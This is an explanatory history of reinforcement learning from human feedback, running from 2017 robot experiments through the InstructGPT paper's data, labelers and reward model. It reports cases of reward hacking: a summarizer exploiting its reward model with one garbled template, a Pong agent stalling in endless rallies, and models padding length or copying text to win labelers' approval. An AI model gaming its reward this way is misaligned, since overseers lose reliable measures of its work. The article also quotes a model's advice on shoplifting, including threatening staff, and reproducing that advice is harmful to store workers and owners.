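# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a production recipe: InstructGPT, the alignment tax, and data quality against model size

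## 2017 to 2020: models that continued text, and a way to train them on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best one. A second model learns from those picks to predict what people will choose, and scores new outputs. Further training then pushes the first model towards outputs with higher scores.

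In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI companies, got training on human comparisons to work on hard tasks with simulated robots and video games. OpenAI applied the method to text in 2019. In January 2022, the company made the InstructGPT language models, which were trained this way, the default in its paid service. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the people it hired to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size, so the preferred model was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Researchers have been studying ever since how much such training weakens a model's other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax, and how far good training data can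 substitute for a larger model. Both problems are hard to understand without knowing how GPT-3 responded to instructions.

### Models that continue text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the early GPT models) comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

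The probabilities depend on the parameters, which start out as random numbers. During pretraining, a program takes a passage of real text, checks how probable the model made each next token, and slightly adjusts every parameter to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, a base model, was ten times as large as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. They tested whether it could do a task from the text in its prompt alone, without any training for that task. In the few-shot setting, the prompt held as many worked examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. In the zero-shot setting, it held an instruction and no examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions,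 GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right zero-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot. The few-shot score matched or beat those of the best models that had been trained on the task and, like GPT-3, answered from memory. Brown and colleagues conceded that an instruction alone is sometimes an unfair test, since even a person may not know what format the answer should take.

Most people, though, type only an instruction. In an example OpenAI later published, the prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind: explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang, and evolution to a six-year-old.

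This is useless as an answer but rather good as a continuation, because a bare line like that on the web plausibly comes from a worksheet or a list of writing prompts, where the next line is another prompt. Worked examples help partly because they make the text look like a page where answers follow questions. Users who understood this could get GPT-3 to do most tasks by wording their prompts carefully, but they had to learn how first. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely and effectively doing what a user wants. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Fortune (2022) remarked that OpenAI already had an alignment problem in the only product it sold.

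### The case for size

In 2020, the best-supported way to improve a language model was to make it larger. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text (about 1.4 tokens per word). They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

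The loss fell along remarkably smooth curves. When data and computing power were plentiful, it followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a drop of 5 percent, and increasing N tenfold lowers the loss by about 16 percent. A similar law held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and for every tenfold increase in computing power they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text.

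This was a strong argument for building GPT-3, and the results supported it. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, and on most tasks the scores rose fairly smoothly with size. But the formula describes the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Extrapolating it from 1.3 billion parameters to 175 billion gives a loss roughly 31 percent lower. The larger model is therefore much better at predicting what follows a request on a web page, which may be another request. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on tasks that people care about.

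### Two other ways to train

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset contains examples of a task done properly, and training makes the tokens in those examples more probable, as in pretraining. Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Prompting was attractive partly because nobody had to collect those examples.

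Imitation also has weaknesses that more examples do not fix. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that this kind of training does not distinguish between an invented fact and an unlucky choice of synonym, because both are departures from the example. It also rewards the model for imitating bad examples. And a model trained only to continue human text must, when used, continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to situations its training did not cover.

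In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. This requires no examples. The program's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. For a simulated robot, the situation might be the positions and speeds of its joints, and the action is how hard to push on each joint. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the model itself is the policy.

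The difficulty is defining the reward. A video game has a score that can serve as one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a formula that measures success. A program trained on a rough formula may score well and still ruin the egg. A person could grade every attempt, but these programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and that much grading would be too expensive.

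### Robots and video games, 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained a second neural network to supply rewards in place of the person. Their system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to collect more of the reward that this network predicted. In the second, a person compared pairs of clips from that training, each one or two seconds long, and marked the left or the right as better, called it a tie, or declined to judge. The third process adjusted the reward network to fit all the choices so far.

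The researchers turned choices into numbers with an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. In the same way, the gap between two clips' predicted rewards gives the probability that a person picks one over the other, and training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit the recorded choices. People make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, so the researchers assumed that one choice in ten is random.

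Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people's comparisons were far more consistent. In the robot tasks, fitting the network to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 choices per task, the method did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each. In Enduro, a racing game, training on people's choices worked better than training on the game's own score, since labelers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the program never got past the first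 level, perhaps because such short clips are hard to understand. The most persuasive demonstration used a task with no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 choices that one of the researchers made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from comparisons, mostly on simpler tasks. Their contribution was to make the method economical. People judged less than 1 percent of what the program did, and for an Atari game the computing cost about $25 and the labels about $36 at the US minimum wage.

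In a side experiment that mattered a good deal for later work, they collected all the human comparisons at the start of training and none afterwards. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which produced endless rallies. The reward network had learned part of the goal from early, clumsy play, but as the policy improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

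### Text, and an unwelcome lesson about labelers

Two years later OpenAI tried the method on language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. For each prompt the model wrote four continuations, and a labeler from Scale AI, a company that supplies human annotation, chose the best. OpenAI used these choices to train a reward model, which was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output a single number instead of token probabilities. OpenAI then trained the policy against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

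A reward model is reliable only on the kind of text its labelers have judged, and a policy free to write anything will eventually produce other kinds. When training on text, Ziegler and colleagues therefore also subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each text the policy now writes, one can calculate how many times more probable it is than it was under the starting model. The divergence is roughly the average of the logarithms of those ratios. The penalty is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the policy drifts. It also keeps the prose fluent, because gibberish is very improbable under the starting model.

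Training for style took little data. With only 5,000 human choices per style, each among four continuations, labelers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 88 percent of the time for positive, happy text and 86 percent of the time for vividly descriptive text. For the positive style, the researchers also trained a model using a different reward, a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 percent of the time.

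The summarization models were trained on 60,000 human choices for each of two collections of text, and they learned mostly to copy. They copied whole sentences from the original 71 percent of the time on posts from the discussion site Reddit, and 98 percent of the time on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The copying was somewhat selective. When a post opened with "hi" or "okay", the model almost always skipped the greeting. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96 percent of the Reddit cases and 84 percent of the news cases, but they liked simply copying the first three sentences even better.

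Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 of the Reddit cases and 29 of the news cases, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The instructions had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. But the researchers thought the human-written summaries were better, and suspected that labelers had favored copying because it is quicker to spot a copied sentence than to check a paraphrase. On Reddit summaries, the researchers picked the same option as the Scale labelers 46 percent of the time and the same option as one another about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing among the four options would give 25 percent agreement. The training had therefore worked as designed, but the labelers' choices did not reflect what the researchers wanted the model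 to learn.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a similar but cruder example, in which a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone should have produced nonsense, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep, and it continued until the training run ended.

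Ziegler and colleagues blamed much of their trouble with summaries on how they had collected human labels. The labels had to come back within about half an hour to keep up with training, which left little chance to catch careless work, so they planned to collect labels in large batches from then on.

### Summaries that people preferred, 2020

Much the same team, Stiennon and colleagues, did this a year later and put most of their effort into the labelers. They hired about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, and paid them by the hour so that nobody gained from rushing. Newcomers went through paid training and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The team used a shared chat room for hard cases and held occasional video calls. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean,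 which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knows the post would miss. In a check on one subset, where guessing between the two options would give 50 percent agreement, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

The dataset again consisted of Reddit posts, each with a short summary that its author had labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, it held 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The team trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning on these summaries. Labelers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries from many sources, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, the team used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a KL penalty for moving away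 from the fine-tuned version. The model received one reward per summary, at the end.

Labelers compared each model's summary with the one written by the post's author. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. Size still helped, since the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was preferred about 70 percent of the time. Labelers also rated its summaries seven out of seven for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the summaries the posts' authors wrote.

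Some of that gap was due to length, because labelers liked longer summaries and the models learned to fill the space allowed. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the 70 percent fell to about 65. They estimated that length explained about a third of the difference between feedback and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters. The gains also carried over to news articles. Without any training on news summaries, the larger feedback model did almost as well on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as a model of the same size fine-tuned on them, and its summaries were about half as long.

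Some of the gap between 61 and 43 may come from better data rather than from comparisons and reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not prove that the training method is worth a factor of ten in size. The supervised models had learned from the summaries Reddit users typed under their own posts, while the feedback models had also learned from thousands of hours of work by trained and supervised labelers. A fair comparison would have required paying those labelers to write an equally expensive set of excellent summaries and fine-tuning a model on them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford it.

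They did test how the amount of data and the model's size affected the reward model. Across seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent. Attempts to clean up the comparisons did not help. Leaving out judgments that labelers had marked as uncertain made the model worse, even though those judgments were less useful for training than confident ones, and dropping the less reliable labelers brought no improvement.

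### Too much of a good score

A coefficient sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages drift. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of coefficients against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and had labelers compare the results with the Reddit authors' summaries. With a strong penalty, and so only light training against the reward model, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted quality kept rising, but the labelers' actual preference levelled off and then fell. At the weakest penalties, higher scores from the reward model went with summaries that labelers liked less.

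At that far end, the summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and went on to swear about it. Posts about a landlord who would not repair a fridge and a roommate who kept the rent got nearly the same summary, with somebody "stubbornly" doing something, three question marks, and a plea for help. The policy had found one template that the reward model scored very highly and applied it to everything.

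The garbled policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, far above the final models behind the win rates, which had divergences of 18 (the smaller model) and 14 (the larger). Over a summary of forty-odd tokens, a divergence of 14 means that the trained model made each token it chose about 1.4 times as probable as before, on average. At 250, the factor per token is in the hundreds.

ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, was a worse target for optimization than the learned reward model. Researchers had used ROUGE as a reward for years. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries for each post, kept the one with the highest score, and varied how many they generated. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model. But the reward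 model was also only a proxy for human judgment, and later research measured how such proxies fail under heavy optimization.

### What one task could not show

Summarizing Reddit posts suits this method unusually well. A labeler can read a whole post in a minute and check whether the summary is faithful. The researchers could define a good summary and train people to apply that definition, but they acknowledged that their own opinion would be a poor standard where people disagree about what a model should do. The posts were also narrow in subject, with more than half from a single forum about relationships. Even for this task, reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone took considerable computation, about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days).

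Stiennon and colleagues suggested that the method would extend to any task where people can compare samples, and named dialogue, translation and question answering, but they had tested none of these. Meanwhile, OpenAI's paying customers were sending GPT-3 all sorts of requests, many of them vague and some with no agreed right answer, and nobody knew whether a single reward model could score them all. The study also didn't measure side effects. Its tests covered only summaries, so they would not have detected whether a model had lost some of its skill at translation or arithmetic.

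## 2021: the prompts, the labelers and the supervised stage of InstructGPT

To train a model to follow all kinds of instructions, OpenAI first needed examples of them, but its customers rarely sent any. GPT-3 users had learned to write the start of a document and let the model continue it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the example prompt "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3."

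OpenAI therefore paid labelers to write three kinds of prompts. For plain prompts, labelers made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, and several queries with the right response to each. For user-based prompts, they drew on applications to the waiting list for OpenAI's API, the paid service through which programmers send text to its models. Applicants had stated what they wanted a model for. To keep them anonymous, one labeler turned the applications into vague task descriptions, and others wrote prompts to match.

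OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on such prompts and the labelers' answers to them, and released a test version in January 2021. Because this model could answer instructions, customers began to send them, and these supplied most of the later prompts. OpenAI took prompts only from the Playground, a web page where customers try out models by hand, and not from customers' finished products. Consent was easier to get in the Playground because a notice appeared whenever someone switched to an InstructGPT model.

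These prompts came from people who had chosen a model that follows instructions, so any comparison that uses them puts the original GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and also ran tests on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

OpenAI removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, and kept at most 200 prompts from any one user. It also split the prompts into training, validation and test sets by user, so that a model could not score well by having trained on similar requests from the same customer. Annotators removed personal information from each prompt before it entered the training set.

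### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted the customers' prompts by use. The largest group, at 45.6 percent, was generation, or writing something new, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12.4 percent, brainstorming 11.2, chat 8.4, rewriting 6.6, summarization 4.2, classification 3.5, closed questions (such as ones about a supplied text) 2.6, and extracting information 1.9. The remaining 3.5 percent, such as "start with where", fit none of these categories.

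Summarization, the one task OpenAI had studied in depth, made up about one in 24 requests. Classification and question answering, which fill most academic test sets because a computer can score them, made up about 18 percent. Most of what customers wanted, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal, had no answer key, so human judgment was the only way to evaluate it. About a quarter of the prompts contained an explicit constraint, such as a length limit, and labelers marked about 8 percent as ambiguous. Over 96 percent were in English.

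The researchers made three data sets from all this, one for each stage of training:

| Stage | Training prompts written by labelers | Training prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine model answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The PPO set needed no human work because the policy writes the answers at that stage and the reward model scores them. The customer prompts in the reward model's set came from about 5,000 customers, an estimate based on the average number of prompts per customer.

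The supervised set has nearly 13,000 examples but fewer distinct instructions. When a labeler wrote an instruction with ten query-response pairs, the researchers could make ten training examples from it, each with one query as the question and the other nine pairs as worked examples in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many distinct instructions there were. The answers were also short. Those to labeler-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, while those to customers' prompts averaged 88. The training and validation answers total about 620,000 tokens, or about 440,000 words.

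The labelers also made mistakes. When asked to find a negative trend in a news article about the US job market, one wrote that unemployment claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, but the article gave the first figure as 866,000.

### The labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. None of them were programmers, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a write-up of a talk by the paper's lead author, Long Ouyang. The researchers generally told labelers to skip judgments that required expertise they lacked.

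Customers' prompts could touch on far more sensitive matters than Reddit summaries did, so the researchers gave candidates a screening test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model answers to customers' prompts, and wrote answers to a few prompts that called for tact. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of about six out of seven when they rated the written answers. They also wanted a team that could recognize offensive speech about many different groups. The law did not allow them to hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

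The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, a respectable rate for such mixed tasks and close to the 73 percent that OpenAI's researchers had reached among themselves on summaries. The test may not be the reason, however, because a separate group of labelers from the same suppliers, hired without it, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. A second labeler would have disagreed with more than a quarter of those choices, and there is no way to tell from the data which ones.

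Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent and Americans 17 percent, with the rest from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. All 19 found the instructions clear, about a third found the work repetitive, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. Fewer than half the team replied, so unhappy labelers may be missing from the results. Ouyang and colleagues did not report wages. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023) includes Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, whom the InstructGPT paper thanks by name, but OpenAI may not have paid $15 an hour in 2021.

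### Helpful first, or truthful and harmless first

The labeling instructions changed during the project. By the final evaluation, labelers had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user put it badly, and does not ramble. A truthful answer does not make things up or mislead, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise. A harmless answer does no physical, psychological or social harm, and does not give bad advice or promote illegal activity.

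These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They could still favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except on high-stakes subjects such as medical advice or loan applications.

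Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Training for these qualities would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they put this off. What a model should refuse depends on where a customer uses it, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

The effect is clear in one example, where the prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested choosing a poorly monitored part of the store, switching bar codes, and bribing or threatening an employee. InstructGPT's answer is better by the standard used for the training data, but a labeler applying the standard of the final evaluation could reasonably prefer GPT-3's useless list of questions.

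The change of standard should therefore have made the final evaluation harder for InstructGPT, so it is unlikely to explain the model's good results. It probably changed the average only a little, because labelers marked 6.9 percent of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. The share in the supervised set was 0.9 percent, so although OpenAI had picked the labelers partly for their tact, they wrote very few examples that required it.

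Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. The researchers suspected that labelers following this instruction had favored answers that hedged, and that the reward model had learned this preference.

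### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of the labelers, who were paid to work under OpenAI's instructions. They did not claim to have aligned it with human values. The researchers' own preferences also mattered, because they wrote those instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The screening test favored candidates who agreed with the researchers, which must have strengthened the researchers' influence.

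OpenAI's customers determined which prompts the model was trained on, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. The paper gives the example of a company that wants to maximize the time people spend on its platform. Labelers saw only the text of a prompt and had to guess what its author wanted. The customers were also not representative of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. OpenAI's rules on how customers may use the API and the cultural values of English speakers also influenced the model.

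Even an accurate average of all these preferences may not be a good target. Ouyang and colleagues thought, for instance, that when a text mostly affects a minority group, the judgments of labelers from that group should perhaps count for more. With only one label per comparison, they could not tell where groups of labelers disagreed. They suggested training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, but conceded that somebody would still have to choose the groups and that no model can suit everyone. They claimed only that the method can align a model with a particular group of people for a particular use. They tested whether labelers who had produced no training data also liked the results, but those labelers came from the same suppliers.

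### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage of training taught GPT-3 to imitate the labelers' answers. For a prompt x and a labeler's answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model assigns to the labeler's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, one with a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6, and one with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing.

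Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters for 16 epochs, or passes through the whole data set. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, and lowered the rate during training to a tenth of its starting value. To discourage memorization, they used dropout, which set a random fifth of the values inside the network to zero at each step. For the largest model, this stage took about 0.13 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

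To see how training was going, they also measured the loss on the validation set, 1,653 prompts with answers that the model did not train on. This validation loss was at its best after a single epoch and then got worse. The usual name for this is overfitting, and the usual response is to stop, because the model is memorizing its examples and losing the ability to handle new ones. But with more epochs, the answers kept getting better, both by the reward model's scores and by people's ratings. The researchers therefore chose their final supervised models by reward score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. (They could do this because a reward model, although it belongs to the next stage, can score any model's answers.)

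### Why the loss was a poor guide

The validation loss measures how much probability the model assigns to one labeler's exact words, but a request for a story has many good answers. As training repeats the same examples, the model assigns more probability to its own choice of words. The loss then jumps wherever a labeler chose different words, even if the model's version is just as good. A person who reads the answer sees only what the model wrote, not the probabilities it assigned to other answers.

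*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes the same effect in pretraining. A model with a billion parameters went through the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its validation loss rose, yet its results on multiple-choice tests kept improving. Suppose the loss on a right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.5 to 3.5. The model has become worse at predicting the right answer, but the gap between the two losses has doubled, so it picks the right answer more reliably.

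The validation set may also have been a poor match for the customers the model was meant to serve. Labelers had written 94 percent of its prompts, and those prompts typically came with short answers, whereas customers mostly wanted longer pieces of writing.

More recent experiments have produced even larger gains from repetition. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on long worked solutions, keeping the number of training steps fixed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than one trained for a single epoch on 51,200 examples. Accuracy levelled off only when the model had memorized its examples almost perfectly, while the validation loss was still rising. Part of the gain came from learning to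 finish answers, which models did 24 percent of the time after one epoch and 89 percent after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues could not fully explain the gains and called this an open problem.

Validation loss can still be a useful guide to answer quality. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on data from four businesses and found that, for a given model, data set and training method, lower loss tended to go with better answers. The rank correlations ran from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always gave better answers. Every training answer in their data had already passed the test later used to judge the models. InstructGPT's training answers came from dozens of people with their own writing habits, so it is not surprising that loss was a weaker guide there.

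How long to train also depends on what the model is for. In programming experiments, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best by the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. Varied answers improve that score, and an overconfident model produces less variety. Overconfidence matters much less for a customer who types an instruction, because they usually read only one answer.

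OpenAI used the 16-epoch models mainly as the supervised baseline in its comparisons. For reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues started from separate models, which they had trained on the labelers' answers for two epochs with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. They had tried one and two epochs with various amounts of pretraining text, and only the 10 percent mix stood out, although the final results did not depend much on the choice.

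## 2021 to 2022: the reward model and the PPO stage

In the supervised stage, GPT-3 learned from answers that labelers had written. In the next two stages, models generated the answers and labelers only judged them. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those judgments, then used PPO to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Rankings and pairs

For each prompt, a labeler rated four to nine answers on a scale of one to seven, marked problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. Answers of similar quality could share a rank. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings and dropped the ties.

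Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. This made ranking a quick way to collect comparisons. The 33,207 training prompts gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. OpenAI's 2020 summarization work had used about 65,000 comparisons.

But the pairs from one ranking overlap a lot. If a labeler ranks answer A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. All 36 pairs also reflect one person's opinion about one prompt.

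Most of the answers came from supervised models and some from earlier PPO policies. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the two stages can alternate, with fresh comparisons for each new policy. They did this only to a limited extent, so the reward model's training data included relatively few answers like the ones PPO training would later produce. A similar mismatch had led to the endless rallies in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment.

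### How a pair becomes a loss

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). The number has no natural unit. It gets its meaning from the model of paired comparisons that Christiano and colleagues had used, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here y_w is the answer the labeler ranked higher and y_l the one ranked lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters θ to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one prompt with K answers, the loss is

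loss(θ) = −(1/P) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)), summed over all pairs

where P is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. The loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the labeler preferred the first answer, and about 1.31 if the labeler preferred the second. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

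Under this loss, training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the response the labeler rejected. When the scores differ by 1, that probability is 0.27 if the labeler agreed with the model and 0.73 if not. When the preferred response scores 3 points higher, the model already gives it a 95 percent chance of being chosen, so the scores change little. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores closely.

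The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged 0. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the loss also doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. An answer that scores 1.2 on an easy question may be no better than one that scores 0.4 on a hard one.

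The 73 percent is a prediction that can be wrong. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarization system with openly available models and compared predicted probabilities with actual choices. The reward model was right more often when the score gap was larger, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the reward models' accuracy by dividing the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 percent by the group left out. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

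### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted during its first pass through the data. Each answer in a set of nine belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass could include eight separate updates on the same text.

They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, one of the items that training averages over before adjusting the parameters. The model processes each of the nine answers once and gives it a score. The program then computes the losses for all 36 pairs from those scores and averages them into the update. Validation accuracy improved a great deal. The change also reduced computation, because handling the 36 pairs separately means processing 72 texts instead of nine.

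Dividing by the number of pairs also gives each prompt equal weight, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Even with this fix, the reward model could train for only one epoch, because a second quickly made it worse on new comparisons. The supervised models had kept improving for 16 epochs while their validation loss rose. The difference makes sense because a reward model's purpose is to predict choices between answers it has not seen, and its validation loss measures this directly. The learning rate mattered much less than the number of epochs, and changes of up to 50% gave similar results. Each batch held 64 prompts, which gave up to 2,304 pairs.

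### One reward model for three sizes

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This was a problem because PPO also needs a value network, which starts as a copy of the reward model.

The other reason for using a smaller reward model was to reduce compute. PPO uses four models at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy, the reward model and the value function. For the largest policy, two of these had 175 billion parameters and two had 6 billion. With a full-sized reward model, all four would have had 175 billion. In early experiments, the smaller reward models produced policies that were just as good.

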